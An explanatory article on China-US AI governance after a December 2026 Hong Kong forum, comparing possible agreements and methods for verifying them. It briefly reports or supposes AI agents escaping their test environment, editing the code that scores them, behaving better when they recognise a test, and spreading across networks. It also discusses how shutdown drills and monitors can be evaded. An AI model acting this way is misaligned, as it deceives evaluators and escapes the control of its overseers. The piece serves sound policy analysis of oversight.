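Senior Chinese AI advisers rejected a general slowdown at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, but they described limits they would support. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported on the advisers' panel the next day, and other outlets' accounts draw on its article.

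Two days before the forum, Amodei and Altman published essays saying that their companies had slowed down. Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost", according to Faisal. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* adds that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for a time in September and asked about a quarter of its product engineers to focus on safety. These delays count against Ma Jihua's claim that no American company would slow down. But nobody in Hong Kong could check them, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments that the company may not keep.

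### What the advisers said in Hong Kong

Gao Wen, the laboratory director who said "development is paramount", argued that countries should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that he wanted regulators to focus on making AI systems trustworthy. He made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

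That exception could cover almost nothing or almost everything. Developers train a frontier model and then test it to find out what it can do, so nearly every new model does something its developer didn't plan. If "design limits" means the permissions a developer gives a system, the rule is much clearer, and OpenAI's agents broke it when they left their test environment in July. The part about goals is harder to apply. An inspector can see whether an agent has edited the code that scores its performance, but nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

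Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. He called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. He wanted mandatory incident reporting for companies, and an agreement between China and the United States on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents must be reported, according to The Free Press Journal.

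Aviation is a stricter model than Gong's argument suggests. China's C919 airliner first flew in May 2017, but Chinese regulators did not certify it until September 2022. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did. An AI regulator with similar powers could hold a finished model back for years or withdraw it from use. Amodei also cites aviation and medicines as fields where safety rules are compulsory. He and Gong could probably agree on much if they discussed what an aviation-style regulator would do and avoided the word "slowdown".

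The comparison also shows that reporting rules alone can't make a government publish its findings. When a China Eastern flight crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators took part in the Chinese inquiry, as international rules allow. Under those rules, a final report is due within a year if possible. In 2025 China's aviation regulator still had not published one, and it said that releasing the findings could endanger national security. The same could easily happen after an AI agent broke into a government network.

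Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, warned that companies may not know in advance when their models will cross the limits set for them. He said recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry. He suggested that stronger mechanisms around models' behaviour might be a better response than slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

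Xue's warning is a problem for Gao's exception, because a rule that restricts only dangerous systems works only if somebody can identify them before they do harm. If developers can't, regulators need checks during training or a limit set well short of the danger, and both would cause delays. Xue didn't draw that conclusion, but his warning supports Amodei's case for pacing better than it supports Gao's case against it.

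The advisers all saw room for cooperation with Washington. Gao said AI would develop faster if everyone cooperated, and that conflict would hurt both sides. He sees cooperation on safety as a way to keep development going, and would be unlikely to support an agreement that mainly delayed it.

### Beijing's programme for governing AI

The Chinese government's own plan for international AI rules involves no slowdown. The government wants the United Nations to lead and developing countries to have more access to AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, the institute Xue leads, now describes WAICO as established.

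Xi argues that many countries should oversee AI together, each with an equal say. In his Shanghai speech in July, he called both developing and governing AI a global effort (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). Some of this cooperation would reduce risk. An escaped AI agent can attack computers in any country, and many governments have few people who could recognise the attack. Training people to recognise such attacks and giving them someone to call would help everyone. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could also give governments a shared account of the evidence, written by neither Washington nor Beijing.

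Other parts mainly serve China's interests. Equal votes would reduce American influence more than Chinese influence, because many developing countries share Beijing's objections to technology restrictions. Wider access would create customers for Chinese models and chips. It could also increase the danger if it meant publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. China's AI programme also offers technical help, but WAICO has no known power to inspect anyone. Beijing could make the programme much more convincing on safety by attaching conditions to access, such as mandatory incident reports.

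Washington would reject a UN-led system in any case. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The two governments are therefore more likely to start with each other. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the most practical subjects are incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by hackers or other groups outside government. Bessent has said the countries need to discuss the last two.

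### Five possible agreements

The table compares five agreements, from the easiest to the most restrictive. Apart from the alert channel, the positions come from advisers, company heads or general statements, and neither government has offered the other a text.

| Agreement | Effect on the follower | What inspectors must see | Chinese position | American position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Low cost, and it may learn from the leader's tests | Test procedures and some results | Experts are interested, but the government has not confirmed an exchange | Bessent expects one |
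| Incident reporting | Low cost | Company records after an incident | Government agreed to a channel; Gong wants compulsory reports | Government agreed to a channel |
| Ban on systems that escape human control | Low, unless it covers open weights | Safeguards, permissions and shutdown tests | Fits Xi's words and Gao's exception | Bessent will discuss such agents but has offered no ban |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | Probably costs the leader more | How a company uses its own models | Officials name the danger but have offered no limit | Amodei wants one; the administration opposes speed limits |
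| Cap on training compute | A common cap lets it catch up | Chips, data centres and what they run | No known offer | Administration opposes it; Amodei prefers other limits |

### Tests and incident reports

Sharing test methods carries two risks. A good test for dangerous biological knowledge contains questions that could help a terrorist, and a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass. The two sides could exchange the design of a test and a few sample questions, and each keep the rest private.

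Inspectors would also need to know that a reported result belongs to the right model, since a company could test a weaker version and release a stronger one. A standard technique called hashing would help. It turns the model's weights into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single number. The company gives inspectors the code at the time of the test, and they later compare it with the code of the model in use. The inspectors never have to see the weights, but they need to be sure which model is running.

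The most important part of an incident-reporting agreement is the definition of an incident. Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access should trigger a report, which would spare officials from arguing over how much harm warrants one. Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, which could make such reports compulsory for Chinese companies.

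Inspectors would still struggle to find incidents that a company hid. Unlike an air crash, which leaves wreckage and victims, an AI agent's escape within a company's own network may leave only a log that the company can delete. A reporting agreement would therefore work best for incidents that harm someone outside the company.

### A ban on systems that escape human control

Neither government wants AI systems that nobody can stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Such agents would threaten the Communist Party's control as well as American companies and banks.

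No developer sets out to build uncontrollable AI, so a ban on it gives engineers very little guidance on what to do differently. To be useful, the ban would have to forbid particular steps that make losing control more likely. The governments could agree, for instance, that no company may release an agent that has permission to copy its own weights or rent computers without a person's approval, and that every company must rehearse shutting its agents down.

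An inspector could watch the drill, but a successful one would be weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may recognise the test and behave better during it, as TC260's framework describes. Surprise drills on agents doing ordinary work would be more convincing, though companies would dislike them because they would interrupt service to paying customers.

The ban would affect Chinese developers more if it covered open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its shutdown controls. A principle Beijing has endorsed many times might then restrict the models it wants to share with the world.

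Some members of Congress want a much wider ban than Gao does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to prohibit AI that is too powerful for people to control. Their bill would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, while Gao would restrict certain systems and let the rest advance. An American negotiator who heard Gao and the two lawmakers call for a ban on uncontrollable AI could easily think they agreed.

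Chen and Chen, in *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector*, reported that experts at a US–China forum in Hong Kong also agreed on the need to restrict military use of AI. Those restrictions could prevent a war, but they would not limit what companies can train.

### A limit on recursive self-improvement

Amodei's November proposal is the most detailed version of this limit. When a company finishes a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and the company could use the model for safety work during it. Amodei would still allow AI to assist human developers, but he wants to prevent an AI from building its successor without people taking part.

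Such a wait could narrow the gap between the two countries. Suppose an American company's new model would let its researchers work 1.5 times as fast. During a 90-day wait, they work at the old speed and do what would have taken 60 days with the new model, so the company loses 30 days. If a Chinese company's weaker model would make its researchers only 1.2 times as fast, the same work would have taken 75 days, so that company loses 15. The gap would then narrow by about 15 days with each generation of models, if both companies produced new generations at the same rate.

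These speeds are invented, but the pattern is likely to hold as long as American models are better at research. The more dangerous the model, the more time its owner would also lose. The owner would lose 60 of the 90 days with a model that tripled the speed of research, and almost none with one that hardly helped.

A Chinese negotiator therefore has less reason to refuse this limit than a general pause. Several prominent Chinese scientists have warned about self-improvement, and Andrew Yao signed the 2024 Beijing statement against autonomous self-improvement. Suspicion of commercial motives remains, however. In June, Anthropic cited the risks of self-improvement when it called for laboratories to slow or pause frontier work. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days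 before.

The limit is very hard to check. An inspector would need to know which models a company's researchers use and what they use them for. If an engineer asks a model to speed up a piece of code, the request looks the same whether the code will serve customers or train the next model. A company could also label forbidden work as safety research, since many experiments are useful for both. Inspectors would have to read internal records and talk to staff, probably for months at a time. Chinese law doesn't clearly cover models that a company keeps for internal use, and American companies have not given full access even to their own embedded evaluators.

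### A cap on training compute

A cap on compute would limit how many arithmetic operations a company may use to train one model. Its great advantage is that operations can be counted. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A draft treaty that MIRI published in 2025 would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of GPT-4's total, and would require monitoring of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. This would stop frontier development in both countries. A milder treaty could set the cap near the size of today's largest runs.

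Any fixed cap on compute gets weaker with time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers under a fixed cap could in two years reach a level of performance that would now take eight times as much compute. The governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would reopen the argument about who gains from it.

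Amodei prefers to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would leave the exact thresholds to an expert agency. OpenAI has similarly proposed limiting how intelligent systems may become until their developers demonstrate adequate safeguards. These rules target the danger more directly than a compute cap does, but a government that distrusts the other side's tests would find a cap easier to accept.

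China has reason to like a common cap, because it would restrict the American companies first. But Beijing would have to declare how much compute it has, including chips it obtained despite American export controls, and this would show Washington where the controls had failed. An American promise not to use the declarations to tighten the controls would help, although Congress might not honour it. A cap is not possible for now because the Trump administration refuses to slow down.

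### Counting chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and Barnett, 2024) sorts ten ways governments could check such agreements by how much access each needs. A government can use satellites, energy data and informants without the other side's permission, but it needs permission to inspect a data centre or a chip factory. The most intrusive methods, which include chips that report their own location or activity, require changes to the hardware.

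Chip declarations are the natural starting point because frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Each country would list its chips and data centres, and inspectors would compare the lists with production and sales records.

Smuggling shows how incomplete such records are. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That wide range reflects how little outsiders know about where the chips went.

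An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 10,000 hidden H100s could repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 58 days, and 140,000 could complete a run fifty times larger in about seven months. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers, who couldn't easily join them into one system, and today's best models may need more computing than even the larger run. Still, a cheating government with that many chips could do serious work outside the agreement.

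Chinese-made chips are another gap, because American sales records don't include them. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, which also produce for a military customer.

### Power stations and satellites

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need power lines, transformers and rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of the biggest ones. A government could watch the other side's construction sites without the other side's permission.

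Smaller sites are harder to detect. An H100 chip with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them need 14 megawatts, roughly what a medium-sized factory uses. Even 100,000 would need only 140 megawatts, about one part in 8,000 of China's average electricity consumption, which is too little to stand out in national power statistics. A satellite might detect the waste heat, but a cheating government could disguise it by putting the chips beside a steelworks or inside a declared data centre that also serves ordinary customers.

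Satellites and power readings also can't show what the chips are doing, because training a new model and answering millions of customers' questions both use a lot of electricity. Training usually keeps many chips busy together for weeks, but this difference has become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training generating answers, which looks more like serving customers. Satellites and power readings are therefore good for finding large undeclared sites but poor for checking how declared ones are used.

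### Records on the chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check declared chips. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the company would keep a full record of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the company to show which run each one came from. They could then repeat a short piece of that run to see whether it produced the same result.

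Inspectors can detect a large secret training run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them (10,000) for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them were used in the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors would catch the violation about 95% of the time. If the run used only 1,000 chips, 300 checks would catch it about 26% of the time, but that few chips couldn't train much.

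The calculation assumes that the chips' records are accurate and that every chip is on the list. But the owner physically holds the chips for years and could tamper with them, and undeclared chips cannot be picked. Shavit's method therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards, and the smuggling estimates show that nobody has done this well so far.

A simpler feature, which is already feasible, verifies a chip's rough location by having the chip answer a signed message from a server at a known place. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. An inspector can use this to learn which region the chip is in, but not what it is computing.

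China has already reacted badly to the idea. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing's suspicion is understandable, since a chip that sends data to an American server might also let Americans shut it down remotely. Americans would be just as suspicious of Huawei chips that sent data to Beijing. Both countries would need to examine the design, and perhaps build the monitoring part together.

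Monitors outside the chips could avoid some of this mistrust. A sealed device on the cables between servers could measure how much data passes between them and report only whether the pattern fits the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, with enough overlap that one failure would not ruin the system. But many of the devices still have to be built and tested against people trying to fool them.

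Governments could exchange declarations and send inspectors within months of an agreement. New security features would take longer because they require a new generation of chips, which usually takes several years to design and produce, and the old chips would stay in use even after that. If Amodei's September warning of a disaster within 6 to 12 months is right, any agreement made in time will have to rely mostly on people and existing hardware.

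### Inspectors and whistleblowers

China and the United States already allow international inspectors into commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the US Senate approved the treaty on the condition that samples taken in the United States could not go to a foreign laboratory. American chemical companies feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies have more reason to worry, because a thief can carry a model's weights away on a small drive.

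Amodei suggests groups such as METR, an American organization, as embedded evaluators. Beijing would hardly trust METR's reports on OpenAI, and Washington would not trust a Chinese group's reports on DeepSeek. A joint team could satisfy both governments, but each company would have to let a rival country's specialists into its offices. The alternative is an inspector from a third country, trusted by both sides, who could read records on the company's own machines but would not be allowed to copy anything.

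Companies could give inspectors access and still mislead them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that companies could write risk reports that meet the law's wording and hide what matters. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework for California's law and kept a separate one for its real decisions. Inspectors would need to question engineers as well as read what managers prepare.

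Those engineers are also the best hope of finding a secret project. A large hidden run would involve dozens of people who install the chips, write the code and see that the results never appear in a product, and any of them might talk. But Moonshot built Kimi K3 with a small staff, so a government could keep a small project among people it had vetted.

Laws in both countries discourage AI company staff from talking to foreign inspectors. China's counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret training run could go to prison. An American who gave company secrets to a Chinese inspector could face charges under the Economic Espionage Act. California protects some whistleblowers at AI companies, but only when they report to American authorities or inside the company. An agreement would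 have to create a legal way for staff to reach the international inspectors. Chinese staff might still not trust it, because their employers and the police control whether they can travel.

### Vague promises and binding limits

The limits China can most easily accept are those whose violation would be hardest to prove. Xi and Trump could both readily sign a promise to keep AI "always under human control" because it doesn't say what a company must stop doing. Gao's exception has the same weakness until someone defines a design limit. A cap on compute or a waiting period before self-improvement would restrict actual projects, but to verify either one, each side would have to let its rival inspect its most valuable companies, which neither has offered to do.

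More precise wording could make the easier promises useful without much new access. The governments could define "human control" as a few specific duties, such as having a person approve any rental of computing power by an agent, and publish the results of shutdown drills. They could also make incident reports compulsory at home and exchange them. These steps wouldn't verify a slowdown, but they would let officials check whether the other side's reports match what victims and outside researchers find.

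The two countries could also rehearse the harder inspections on something that isn't secret. In 2009, British and Norwegian teams practised inspecting the dismantling of a dummy nuclear weapon, so inspectors could train without learning how to build a bomb. Moonshot has already published the weights of Kimi K3, so it has less to lose from letting inspectors examine how it trained that model. An American company could offer a retired model in exchange. Inspectors from both countries would then try to confirm how much compute each training run had used, while another team tried to hide some of it.
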